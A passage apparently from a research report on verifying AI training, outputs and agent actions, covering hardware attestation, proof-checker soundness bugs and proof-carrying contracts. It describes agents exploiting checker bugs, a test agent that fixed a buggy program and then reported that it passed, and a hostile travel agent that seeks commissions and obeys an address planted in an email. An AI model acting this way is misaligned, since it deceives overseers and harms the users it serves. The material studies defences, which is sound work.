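Suppose two providers each train a model for 8,000 steps from the same starting weights and end up with different results. Both saved a fingerprint every 400 steps. The referee finds the first pair that differs, and both providers repeat the 400 steps leading up to it, this time recording a fingerprint every 20 steps. They then repeat the 20 steps before the first mismatch in the new fingerprints and record one at every step. After rerunning 420 steps, or about 5% of the training, they know the exact step at which their results first differed.

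A single step of a large model still takes too much computation for the referee, so the providers list fingerprints for every operation in that step. The referee finds the first operation, such as a matrix multiplication, where the providers' inputs match but their outputs differ, and runs only that operation. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The same procedure works for a single answer.

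Honest providers with different GPUs could get different results because of rounding, so Arun and colleagues also wrote a library, RepOps, that fixes the order in which numbers are added. It made a Llama model with 1 billion weights 58% slower to answer and 67% slower to train on one type of GPU. For a model with 8 billion weights, answering took about twice as long. On an older GPU, training the smaller model took almost five times as long. The version they tested supported only 32-bit numbers and jobs that fit on a single GPU, so it wouldn't work for a frontier model.

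Arun and colleagues estimated that a cryptographic proof took at least 10,000 times as much computation as the original calculation, while their method took less than ten times as much. FlashProve has since closed much of that gap.

The method needs at least one honest provider. If all of them return the same wrong answer, the referee has no dispute to settle. The method suits models with public weights, which many companies can run. For a closed model, someone else would need a copy of the weights. A regulator could hold one, but developers would probably object.

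### Trusting a chip instead of a proof

*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, a prototype by the non-profit Future of Life Institute and the start-up Mithril Security. It uses a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that most servers already contain. When the server starts, the chip records hashes of its firmware and important system files. AICert adds hashes of the training code, the data and the finished weights, and the chip signs the record. Anyone who has the declared files can check them against the hashes.

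AICert therefore supports the training claim. To support the identity claim, the server that answers users would need to attest to its loaded weights in the same way. Aguirre and Millet consider this link necessary.

AICert does not cryptographically prove the calculation itself, and Mithril Security's *Welcome to AICert!* says it does not slow training. But the documentation tells people not to use AICert in production. In 2024 it worked only for fine-tuning and only on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and no third party had audited it. Someone also has to inspect the training code, the data and AICert itself, because AICert can produce a correct record of training on poisoned data.

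Both descriptions of AICert promise "irrefutable proof", which is too strong because a signature is only as reliable as the chip that makes it. Song notes that users of attestation have to trust the manufacturer's master keys, its firmware, and the chip's resistance to attacks that extract secrets from its physical behaviour. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip without adding any circuits, by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon. Such a change is nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. A hospital may reasonably accept these risks, since it already relies on the same manufacturers for its other computers, but two rival governments probably wouldn't.

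### Matching an audit to the model and data

Some audits happen long after the event. A bank customer might ask a year later why a model turned down her loan application, and the bank could give the auditor a different model or a cleaned-up copy of the training data. Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024), in *Holding Secrets Accountable*, prevent this with a system called Arc:

1. Training produces a short cryptographic receipt that links the model to the data.
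2. Each prediction extends the receipt with the customer's details and the result, and the customer keeps it.
3. In an audit, the data owners, the bank and the customer supply their files again, and the system checks them against the receipt.

The audit uses multi-party computation, in which several computers calculate a result together without seeing one another's data. The auditor could, for example, look for the training examples that most influenced the decision, without reading any of them. If a participant deliberately stops the audit, the others can tell who did it.

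The audit's privacy and correctness depend on at least one computer in each secret computation being honest. Lycklama and colleagues' consistency check is up to 10,000 times faster than earlier methods, and its data is up to a million times smaller. But the receipt shows only that the audit used the original files, so if the training data was wrong from the start, the audit will use the wrong data.

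Certificates for training, test scores and identity need a similar link. A test-score proof might refer to a whole-number copy of the weights, while the identity proof refers to the floating-point version, which has a different fingerprint. Both proofs can be valid without showing that the tested model is the one in use. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, propose linking the stages through shared commitments, so that each proof starts from the file the previous one ended with. They knew of no system that did this from the raw data to the final answer.

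### Recording the evidence before judging it

Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants inspectors to be able to check an AI data centre even if its owner is a hostile government. Neither side has to trust the other's chips. The design separates recording what happened from judging whether it was allowed:

1. Simple devices on the network cables hash all the data that enters or leaves a group of AI servers.
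2. The inspectors receive only the hashes. The operator keeps the data, or a way to reproduce it exactly.
3. Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random, and the operator loads the matching data into an isolated set of computers in its own building.
4. At least three systems, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, rerun the work and check whether it followed the rules, such as using only approved models.
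5. The systems release a short verdict if they all agree. Otherwise, people investigate.

The recording devices run all the time and handle secret data, so they need to be simple enough to leave an attacker little to exploit. The judging software can be much more complicated because it runs in isolation and on only a small sample. Inspectors can also recheck old records with better software, so tests that don't exist yet could later expose a cheater.

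To repeat a calculation exactly, the judging computers need the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, the way the operator divided the work among the chips, and the number of requests the chips processed together. Only the last, a single number, changes from moment to moment. Cankaya would switch from rerunning the work to zero-knowledge proofs if they became practical enough.

The design is a working draft, and much of it still needs to be built and tested. It depends on guards and physical inspections, because an operator could try to get data past the recording devices by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya hopes to keep its cost below 10% of the cost of the AI hardware, and ideally below 1%.

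As with sampled training runs, a mismatch can come from a technical fault rather than cheating. Treating every mismatch as cheating would soon wreck an agreement, so Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate, and leaves the details to people with arms control experience.

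## How far the proof checker can be trusted

The sixth premise is that the checker is sound. In 2026, people working with AI models found several ways to make popular proof checkers accept false theorems. Developers fixed the known flaws quickly, and some checkers now come with proofs of their own soundness. But even a perfect checker will approve a valid proof of the wrong theorem, and that problem is harder to fix. (In this section, "kernel" means the core of a proof assistant.)

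A proof checker that accepts even one false theorem is useless. Suppose it accepts a proof that 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides by any number y gives 0 = y, so a developer could prove that a network's output is always 0 and never exceeds any limit. This would work for any network, however bad, and the developer wouldn't need to run a verifier.

### What a buyer has to trust

The trusted computing base is everything that must be correct for a certificate's acceptance to guarantee that its claim is true. Appel and colleagues tried to minimize it for proof-carrying machine code and got it down to 2,668 lines. SpecialJ, an earlier proof-carrying system for Java, needed 36,000 lines, and other Java systems 50,000 to 200,000.

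| Part of the trusted computing base | Lines |
| --- | --- |
| What each processor instruction does | 1,005 |
| How numbers encode the instructions | 460 |
| Rules of logic and arithmetic | 295 |
| What counts as safe | 105 |
| The checker | 803 |

Stating the claim takes 1,865 lines, or 70% of the total. A mistake there is as serious as a mistake in the checker. For example, if the description of the "add" instruction is wrong, the proof will be about a processor that differs from the real one.

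A proof checker's size matters because longer programs tend to have more bugs. Appel and colleagues cite a finding that the first web browsers with Java had about one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, their own system would have about one such bug and SpecialJ about twelve. The rate is only a rough guide, since BCF's checker for Linux had 13 bugs in about 5,000 lines.

A line count can also leave out code that the checker depends on. Appel and colleagues therefore used no software libraries and only two operating system functions, one to read the file and one to quit. The checker's machine code is short enough for a person to inspect, so a very careful buyer doesn't have to trust the compiler either.

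### The bugs of 2026

Proof assistants have long had soundness bugs. In early 2026, the public bug list for Agda, another proof assistant, had 74 closed entries for proofs of falsehood and 9 open ones. But AI has made these bugs much easier to find. In March, Claude Opus 4.6 helped find seven proofs of falsehood in Rocq.

Patrick Hulin found a flaw in Lean's kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers released a fix on 22 July. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), only malicious code running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the flaw, and such code could already defeat the checker in cruder ways.

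The next bug was more embarrassing. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. From 6, for example, the sequence is 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Lean's kernel accepted the "disproof", and so did a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker.

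*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains what went wrong. Lean's kernel did not check one part of a complicated kind of definition. Nanoda did check that part, but the old version had an unrelated flaw, which its developers had fixed about a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. In the part that Lean's kernel didn't check, the false proof used an expression that the old nanoda accepted. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda.

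On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the false proof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later, and a patched version came out the same day.

They then looked for more. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI ran a cybersecurity AI on the kernel and found several other programming mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), the notes for the August release, lists five soundness bugs, including the two from July. That release still had at least one more, because its official kernel accepted a false proof in Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* that nanoda and most of the other independent checkers reject. The developers have since fixed this flaw too.

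Some false proofs bypass the kernel by exploiting compiled code. Lean lets a proof run compiled code and trust the answer, which is much faster than having the kernel do the calculation. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a function for splitting text that gave one answer by its mathematical definition and another when compiled. The security company Trail of Bits used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean's list of the axioms behind the proof included one that amounts to trusting the compiler, so a buyer who reads the list can reject such a proof.

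### Rechecking a proof in isolation

A Lean file can run arbitrary code while Lean builds it. A malicious file could therefore change how Lean displays a theorem, or take over the computer checking it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends extra precautions for proofs that may be malicious, including AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed.

The main precaution is a program called Comparator. As Lean's *Comparator* describes it, the process works like this:

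1. The buyer writes the theorem, without a proof, in a file that the seller can't change.
2. Comparator builds the seller's file in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the code can touch.
3. It exports the finished proof as plain data, which can't run any code.
4. It confirms that the seller's theorem, and every definition the theorem relies on, matches the buyer's.
5. It confirms that the proof uses only axioms that the buyer allows.
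6. It runs the proof through Lean's kernel again and, if the buyer chooses, through nanoda.

The buyer must still trust the sandbox, the operating system, the hardware and Comparator. The buyer also must not have opened the seller's file on the same computer beforehand, because the file could have altered the buyer's copy of the theorem.

Comparator would have blocked the compiled-code trick and Hulin's bug, but not the Collatz proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) says the flaw behind that proof worked even through Comparator, because the faulty definition survives the export. Two of the five soundness bugs in the August list could also get past Comparator if the buyer ran only Lean's own kernel.

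### What a second checker adds

*Lean4Lean* (2024) lists three defences against mistakes in a proof assistant: testing, independent reimplementation and formal verification. Testing is good at catching common mistakes, but soundness bugs are rare and usually occur in cases the developer never thought of. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection of tests, partly makes up for this by including known false proofs, so that a bug found in one checker can be used to test the others.

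Independent checkers work very well against accidental errors. If two checkers each accept one faulty proof in a thousand, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only about one in a million. This calculation doesn't apply to an attacker, who chooses the proof after studying both checkers.

An attacker needs a flaw in every checker. The flaws can differ, but one proof must exploit them all, because a faulty step that Lean accepts is useless if nanoda rejects it. This was easy in the Collatz proof because Lean completely ignored one part of the definition, so that part could contain whatever was needed to exploit the flaw in nanoda.

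Using more checkers makes an attack harder. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of knowing a usable flaw in any one checker. If the flaws are unrelated, the chance of knowing one in every checker is 4% with two checkers and about 0.03% with five, and the attacker must still make the flaws work together. But checkers are often related. Lean4lean, another checker, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its author had carried over the kernel's method for that kind of definition. Some of the Arena's 36 checkers seem, from their names, to be variants of nanoda.

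An out-of-date checker is also less useful, because bug reports are public and an attacker can try the reported flaws on a buyer who still uses last month's version. De Moura's group now updates nanoda daily in its own tools for this reason.

### Checkers with their own proofs

A verified checker comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes how the summer's bugs led him to write one. His first attempt justified each of its steps in a simpler logic based on set theory. It could handle a sizeable part of Lean's mathematical library, but it was too slow for practical use. His later checker, con-leche, has one general proof of soundness instead, so it doesn't have to justify each step while running.

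Con-leche and a second verified checker, con-ron, were both available in time for the Riemann hypothesis. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, the checkers' soundness proofs assume only set theory, which most mathematicians accept as a foundation. These proofs protect against both programming mistakes and an undiscovered contradiction in Lean's logic. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency.

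An incomplete soundness proof can miss bugs in the parts it doesn't cover. Lean4lean also has a proof of soundness in progress, but in August the proof didn't yet cover the kind of definition behind the Collatz bug. De Moura thinks finishing that part of the proof would have revealed the bug.

Even a complete proof of con-leche's correctness leaves gaps. Con-leche is written in Lean but runs as compiled code, and Trail of Bits found that compiled Lean code can behave differently from its definition. Some other checker also has to check the proof about con-leche. These gaps seem much harder to exploit than a mistake in an unverified checker, because the attacker would need a proof that triggers a compiler bug in just the right way.

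A verified checker can also be too strict. Sutherland recorded that the versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 declined the Riemann hypothesis proof because they didn't support one kind of definition in it. A newer version of con-leche accepted the proof. A buyer can tolerate a checker that sometimes refuses a good certificate, as long as someone can fix the checker.

### Two readings of the Collatz episode

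One reading is that the small kernel failed. The whole design relies on it being simple enough to trust, and it accepted a contradiction. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, says the flaw affected every version of Lean 4, which had its first stable release in September 2023. The flaw had therefore probably gone unnoticed for almost three years. Brossard adds that anyone who had used Lean for a formal security certification would have to recheck the proofs. He also quotes de Moura: "This is going to keep happening."

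The title of Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* suggests a more specific complaint, that Lean's kernel does too much. Breitner gives this some support with a tool that rebuilds all of Lean's definitions of the troublesome sort from five basic ones and proves that the rebuilt versions behave as they should. In principle, a kernel could leave the complicated cases to a tool like this and would then have less code that could contain bugs.

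The episode can also be read as a success for open checking. Kumar published the whole proof, someone else found the fault in three days, and the fix took an hour. De Moura stresses that this was a programming mistake, not a hole in Lean's theory, and that fooling both checkers took two separate bugs. Because a proof is a file that people can keep, a buyer can recheck all the old certificates after each fix, usually in minutes, and find out whether any of them relied on the bug.

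The second reading is right about Lean but may be too optimistic about certificates for AI models. Everyone who heard that a famous conjecture was false had a reason to look for a mistake. A false certificate that a network's output stays below 2.1 would attract no such scrutiny, especially if the developer sent it only to one buyer. The buyer would have to rely on the checkers being sound when they checked the certificate, or on somebody else finding the bug later.

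It isn't clear how likely AI models are to exploit bugs in a proof checker unprompted. Breitner has not seen a model exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to, and dismisses the apparent cases as publicity stunts. But training can lead a model to a loophole without anyone asking it to find one. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, report that at least three proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to prove theorems, relied on a bug in one of Lean's outer layers. Lean reported success for these proofs although its kernel had never properly checked them.

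### Valid proofs of the wrong theorem

A proof can be flawless and still establish nothing useful about the model, because the formula it proves may not mean what the buyer thinks it means. These examples are invented, but each contains a kind of mistake common in Lean.

| Mistake | What the claim is supposed to say | What goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subtraction that stops at zero | "Stop" never scores less than "yield": stop − yield ≥ 0 | If the scores are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean counts 2 − 3 as 0, so the claim is true of every network |
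| Division by zero | The share of harmful answers is below 1% | Lean counts 0 ÷ 0 as 0, so a model passes a test with no questions |
| Conditions that contradict each other | The network says "stop" for every picture with brightness from 0 to 1 that is within 0.01 of the photograph | If the photograph's file uses a scale of 0 to 255, there are usually no such pictures, so the claim is true of every network |

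Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for mistakes like these in five collections of problems used to test AI provers, which held about 10,000 problems when different versions of the same collection were counted separately. Automatic tools raised 4,833 warnings, many of them about subtraction or division. In 398 cases the tools proved that something was wrong, for example by finding a counterexample. Half of the 398 came from one collection that stated its problems as axioms, which lets a prover "solve" a problem by citing it. The results therefore don't show that 4% of the statements were mathematically wrong, but the collections had been in wide use with these faults.

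Wrong statements can be harder or easier to prove than the right ones. In one test, two AI provers solved none of 20 faulty problems, which were impossible to prove as stated. After people corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. An impossible claim is only a nuisance to a buyer, because it will never get a certificate. A claim that is too weak is more dangerous. The AI prover Aristotle once proved a weaker version of a problem than the mathematician Paul Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed the mistake until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

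When an AI writes the statement as well as the proof, the statement often fails to capture the intended problem. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) examined 314 statements that an automated system had produced from ordinary maths problems and then proved. About 74% were true and not trivial, but the paper estimates that only 43% captured the original problem. The others included true side facts that didn't answer the question. That 43% estimate is rough because it comes from one person's review of 45 examples.

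A proof can also assume what it is supposed to show. *A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4* (2026) labels its entries by how much they prove. Of 20 entries that prove less than the full textbook result, 11 include the textbook's conclusion among their assumptions, which the library discloses. A developer who wanted to mislead a buyer could do the same without a label, and hide the assumption in a definition thousands of lines from the theorem.

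Comparator detects changes a seller makes to the buyer's theorem, but it doesn't check whether the theorem was a good one, or whether the seller gave useful answers in the parts the buyer left blank. Lean's documentation gives the example of a challenge to determine whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. A seller could define the answer as "the Riemann hypothesis" and correctly prove that the hypothesis is true exactly when the answer is, without showing whether the hypothesis is true.

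### When the proof is about a different program

Even a well-written claim may be about a simplified copy of the model. In one trial, researchers asked an early version of Google's Gemini to write a test for a sorting program that contained a deliberate mistake. Gemini corrected the program while writing the test and then reported that the program passed. An AI asked to translate a model into Lean could similarly correct the model's flaws, and the proof would then apply to the corrected version instead of the one being sold.

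The proof may also leave out the layers beneath the program. Someone who looked for bugs in a program with a Lean proof found two, and neither contradicted the proof. One allowed an attacker to stop the program from working, which the specification didn't forbid. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ software that every compiled Lean program needs. An attack called Rowhammer exploits the hardware. It changes data in a memory chip by repeatedly reading the neighbouring rows, but in most formal descriptions of a computer, reading memory changes nothing.

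Neural networks usually compute with floating-point numbers, but until August 2026, Lean's built-in floating-point numbers had no mathematical definition that a proof could use. Version 4.33.0 added one, and the developers compared it with real hardware on a standard set of test cases. This comparison is good evidence that the definition matches the hardware, but doesn't prove it.

### Who reads the claim

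The buyer, or an expert the buyer trusts, has to read the claim. The developer has an incentive to make it weak, and an AI that wrote both the claim and the proof may have made the claim easy to prove.

Experts had already read the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published it in a refereed journal, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, 16 months before the proof appeared. The maintainers of Lean's main library also review the statements in it. Without such a review, anyone can name a complicated formula "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove it, as the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns.

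If the specification for a new claim about an AI model were as long as Appel and colleagues', one expert reading 100 lines an hour would need about 19 hours to read it, and a sensible buyer would want more than one reader. Writing a good specification and arguing about it would take much longer, but people would have to do this only once for each kind of claim. When the developer releases a new model, only the fingerprint of the weights and perhaps a few numbers change, and reading those changes takes minutes.

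This is manageable for a few standard claims but not for a large number of new ones. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, about 45% of them with some Lean code. According to Xena, that code had still not been systematically tested a month later.

AI can help experts check whether a Lean statement matches the original problem in English. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for differences between the two. It found 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. An expert can still use the warnings to decide where to look first, but would miss about one error in eleven by relying on them alone. Newer models may do better.

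A buyer can also test a claim before trusting it. For example, if a developer can produce a certificate for a network that always answers "yield", the claim about stop signs is worthless. Automatic tools can look for contradictory conditions by trying to prove that no picture satisfies them. These tests are easy to run and would catch all three mistakes in the table, but they can't show that the claim covers everything the buyer cares about.

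### What cryptographic checkers assume

The cryptographic proofs about training, test scores and identity have a different trusted computing base. Lean's kernel should never accept a false theorem. A cryptographic checker may accept a false claim with a tiny probability, and that probability is usually tiny only if the developer can't solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is too hard. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, and a large quantum computer could solve some of them. Most experts also thought the Exponential Time Hypothesis was safe until October 2026.

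Some systems also need a secret random number when they are first set up. Anyone who keeps a copy can forge proofs that the checker will accept. Usually many people each contribute part of the number and then destroy their part, so nobody can forge proofs this way if at least one of them is honest.

The equations can be wrong too. When ZKAudit rounds 7/2, its equation is 16 = 4b + r, and b = 4 is the only answer because r must be at least 0 and less than 4. If a programmer forgets to enforce that limit on r, b = 1 with r = 12 also works, and a developer could "prove" that 3.5 rounds to 1. The cryptography would be sound, but the proof would allow false results throughout the training run.

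Engineers use solvers to look for missing limits of this kind, but the solvers can be wrong too. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* reports that a misplaced check in cvc5, a popular solver, could have made faulty equations look correct. TBTL found the bug while testing its own verification tool and has fixed it.

A suspicious cryptographic proof is also harder to investigate. Gopinathan could examine the Collatz proof step by step because every step was in the file. A succinct proof doesn't contain those steps, and a zero-knowledge proof is designed to hide them. If the short proof shows only that Lean's kernel accepted a full one, it is exposed to any bug in that version of the kernel. The buyer couldn't run a repaired kernel on the short proof, so the developer would have to keep the full proof and be willing to produce a new certificate.

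## Certifying outputs and surrounding software in place of the model

A developer can require a safety certificate for each action a model takes, such as making a payment or deleting a file, without proving anything about the model's weights. The size of each proof then depends on the action and the rule it must follow, not on the number of weights. The developer can also prove properties of the ordinary software that limits what the model can do.

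### A travel agent that has to prove every step

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, give the example of a family that hires a travel agency's AI agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The family can't inspect the agent, which may favour hotels that pay the agency. The two sides therefore sign a contract, written in a formal language, with three rules that must hold at every moment:

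- The agent commits at most 2,000 euros, including fees.
- The passport goes only to the consulate.
- Every hotel it books has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The agent runs inside a closed environment called the Airlock, which holds the passport and the agency's 300-euro fee. The agent can affect the outside world only through a few tools, and each time it uses one it must attach a Lean proof that the rules will still hold. The Airlock itself computes what the agent has to prove, just as the kernel recomputed the formula for a packet filter. If the proof is valid, the Airlock carries out the action. Otherwise it blocks the action and returns an error message, and the agent can try something else.

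Suppose the agent has already committed 900 euros of a 2,000-euro budget and wants to book another hotel for up to 1,200. It would have to prove that 900 + 1,200 is at most 2,000, which is false, so no proof exists. The proof also has to cover everything the tool might do. If a payment could incur a fee of up to 20 euros, the agent has to prove that the total stays within budget even with the full fee.

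The agent in the example behaves badly:

| What the agent tries | What the Airlock does | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission | Rejects it | The hotel has no rating |
| Ask for a rating, then ask again for a better one | Returns 5 both times | The first rating is final |
| Book Hotel Aurora, rated 8, for 900 euros | Makes the booking | All three rules still hold |
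| Send the passport to an address planted in an email | Rejects it | The address is not the consulate's |
| Claim the fee before the visa arrives | Rejects it | The job is unfinished |
| Claim the fee once the trip and visa are ready | Pays 300 euros | The contract's goal holds |

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the rules hold throughout for any agent, including a malicious one. The Airlock enforces them without detecting the commission or identifying the email as a trick, because a hostile agent can only submit requests and proofs, and a false statement has no proof.

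The guarantee doesn't ensure that the agent chooses sensibly. Hotel Aurora may be terrible value at 900 euros a night, and the booking leaves only 1,100 euros for the other two nights. The agent could also do nothing, in which case the Airlock would refund the 300 euros after 30 days and the family would have no holiday.

The proofs also rely on facts that the Airlock can't check. An AI model rates the hotels from photos and reviews, and the contract assumes its ratings are correct. A hotel with enough fake reviews could get an 8, and the proof for the booking would still be valid. Similarly, if the booking tool's description states that a hotel can't charge more than the agreed amount, but a hotel does, the family goes over budget even though every proof was correct. The family also has to trust the proof checker, the rest of the Airlock's software, and the hardware attestation that shows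 which software is running.

### When an ordinary check is enough

A short program can enforce a spending limit and a list of approved recipients without proofs, by adding up the payments and looking up each recipient. *AgentCap* (2026) describes a more elaborate system, called a policy engine, which checks each request without needing a proof from the agent and issues a short-lived signed token for that exact action. It also tracks where the details of a request came from, so it can allow a payment that the user asked for and block one whose recipient came from a document the agent had read.

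Proofs are useful when a rule is easy to state but hard to apply. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. Saying that the car must not crash is much easier than listing every situation in which accelerating would lead to a crash. Whoever writes a policy engine has to do that analysis in advance, and will probably ban many safe manoeuvres as a precaution. With proofs, the rule can be that the car must not crash, and the car's software has to find an argument that each manoeuvre obeys it.

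The travel contract doesn't show this advantage very well. Its rules are simple comparisons, and in some proofs the agent just has Lean calculate whether the statement is true. The Airlock could have done that calculation without a proof.

The same is true of many financial rules. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes a gateway that lets a trading agent place an order only if Lean can prove that the order obeys the firm's limits. Compliance staff write the limits in English, and Aristotle, an AI prover, translates them into Lean. One sample rule forbids trades of more than 10% of the firm's available daily capital. Even a faithful translation would allow ten trades of 9% each, which the staff may not have intended. Rashie considers the translation the main weak point, since an attacker who can influence it can change the rule without tampering with Lean. The paper's claim of "cryptographic-level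 compliance certainty" is therefore too strong.

### Proofs about actions that hide the data

A company may want to prove to an outsider, without revealing its accounts, that its agent followed a rule. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes turning the rule into equations and attaching a succinct cryptographic proof to the agent's action.

In this translation, zero means true and any positive number means false. Suppose an agent may pay only accounts 3 and 8, and only up to a limit. For a payment to account r, the rule becomes

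(r − 3)² × (r − 8)² + L

where L is 0 if the amount is within the limit and 1 if it isn't. A small payment to account 8 gives 0, so it is valid. A small payment to account 5 gives 4 × 9 = 36, and an excessive payment to account 8 gives 1. "Or" becomes multiplication, because a product is zero if either factor is. "And" becomes addition, which works because no term is ever negative, so one violation can't cancel out another.

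The certificate identifies the rule and the version of the software that translated it, and contains the action, the public data, the settings of the proof system and the proof. The receiver doesn't have to see the private data or trust the agent. But a company with a secret budget has to commit to that budget beforehand. Otherwise, it could make up a budget and prove that the invoice fits it.

Gabbay presents a mathematical method and a roadmap, but was still working on a practical implementation when the paper came out. The resources needed to produce such proofs for real agents are therefore unknown. Gabbay also notes that a certificate doesn't show that the rule was a wise choice or that the translation software has no bugs.

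### Certificates for the steps around a language model

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) comes closer to a working system, with 22 types of certificate written in Lean. They cover the calculations that other software does with a language model's output, such as counting how many claims in an answer are supported by a set of documents. The framework isn't meant to prove that an answer is correct.

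One type of certificate counts contradictions separately, and the system blocks the answer if the count passes a threshold. For example, a medical system might report that 95% of a recommendation has support in its sources, while the drug's own label contradicts the remaining claim, that the drug is safe for a patient with poor kidney function. In a test on public question-and-answer data, this method caught every contradiction that Koomullil had planted and wrongly blocked 6.4% of the other cases. A simpler method based on text similarity had to wrongly block 26.6% to catch them all. Lean checks only the counting, while a machine-learning model, which can be wrong, determines whether a document contradicts a claim.

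Another type is closer to the travel contract. An agent based on GPT-5 managed files in a closed test environment, and a gate checked each action against rules about which files the agent could touch and how many it could delete. Koomullil had planned to trick the agent with hidden instructions, but GPT-5 refused more than 95% of them, so Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe actions directly.

The gate blocked 12 of the 18, compared with 5 for a list of forbidden commands. It didn't block any of six legitimate but destructive actions. Koomullil had set a target of 95% and reports the result as a failure, but the gate applied its rules without mistakes. Five of the six actions it missed were deletions allowed by a limit of five, and it blocked the sixth deletion in that series. The other was an attempt to move a recently changed file, which the gate missed because its rule about a file's age didn't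 cover moves. The experiment is small, but it shows how a sound gate can still let an agent delete five important files.

### Answers with a proof for a later audit

Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, apply the idea to answers that someone may have to defend years later, such as a tax calculation. They call it proof-carrying output:

1. The AI returns an answer with a proof that it follows from the input documents under published rules.
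2. The user checks the proof with an independent program.
3. Before acting on the answer, the user commits to the question, the rules, the answer, the proof, the time and the version of the checker, and records the commitment in a ledger that nobody can edit afterwards.
4. If there is an audit, the user reveals the proof.

The ledger stops the user from inventing a better justification afterward. Recording the checker's version lets an auditor tell whether the user relied on a version with a known bug.

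Avni and colleagues built working examples for tax, self-driving cars and explanations of recommendations. They exclude ordinary prose and don't try to show that the inputs are genuine or the rules are right. A certificate could prove that someone owes a certain amount of tax on the income in a signed document, but not that the document lists all their income. They also suggest that regulators publish small language models that can write proofs about the regulators' rules, so that each taxpayer's software wouldn't need its own method for writing such proofs.

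### Models that prove their own answers

In these schemes, either the model itself or a separate prover can produce the proof. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained a model to produce an answer together with a proof for a fixed, hand-written checker.

The test problem was to find the largest number that divides two given numbers. For 30 and 42 the answer is 6, and the proof is the pair 3 and −2, because 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. The checker confirms this equation and that 6 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 30 and 42 must also divide 3 × 30 − 2 × 42, which is 6, so no number larger than 6 can divide both. No wrong answer can pass both checks, whichever model produced it.

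| Training of a model with 6.3 million weights | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers with proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for proofs that the checker accepts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers with proofs and the intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The best self-proving model is slightly less accurate than the ordinary model, but it is more useful to someone who must avoid mistakes, because the user can discard the answers it fails to prove, about 40 in 1,000. The ordinary model gets about 2 in 1,000 answers wrong, and the user doesn't know which.

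The method needs a separately trained model for each kind of problem and someone who can write a checker. Amit and colleagues note that developers have widely adopted a related technique, training models on a checker's verdicts. This can improve a model at a task, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular answer is correct unless the checker also runs during use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) draws the same distinction and observes that most systems with a prover and a verifier have served mainly to train models.

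In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) trained a model to act as the checker for tasks where nobody can write an exact one. A weaker but trusted model questions a stronger, untrusted one and then decides whether to accept its claim. In their main experiment, GPT-4o tried to convince GPT-4o-mini that a program did what its English description required. Half the programs contained a small bug. After training on these conversations, the weaker model was up to about 11% more accurate than if it had trained alone.

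Hammond and Adam-Day prove that, in an ideal version of this training, the best strategies amount to a valid proof system. Real training may not find those strategies, and the trained checker still made mistakes. Nobody has proved anything about the checker, which is a neural network, so its acceptance is evidence rather than a certificate. A later, more persuasive model might also find arguments that fool the checker.

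### How ARIA changed its plans

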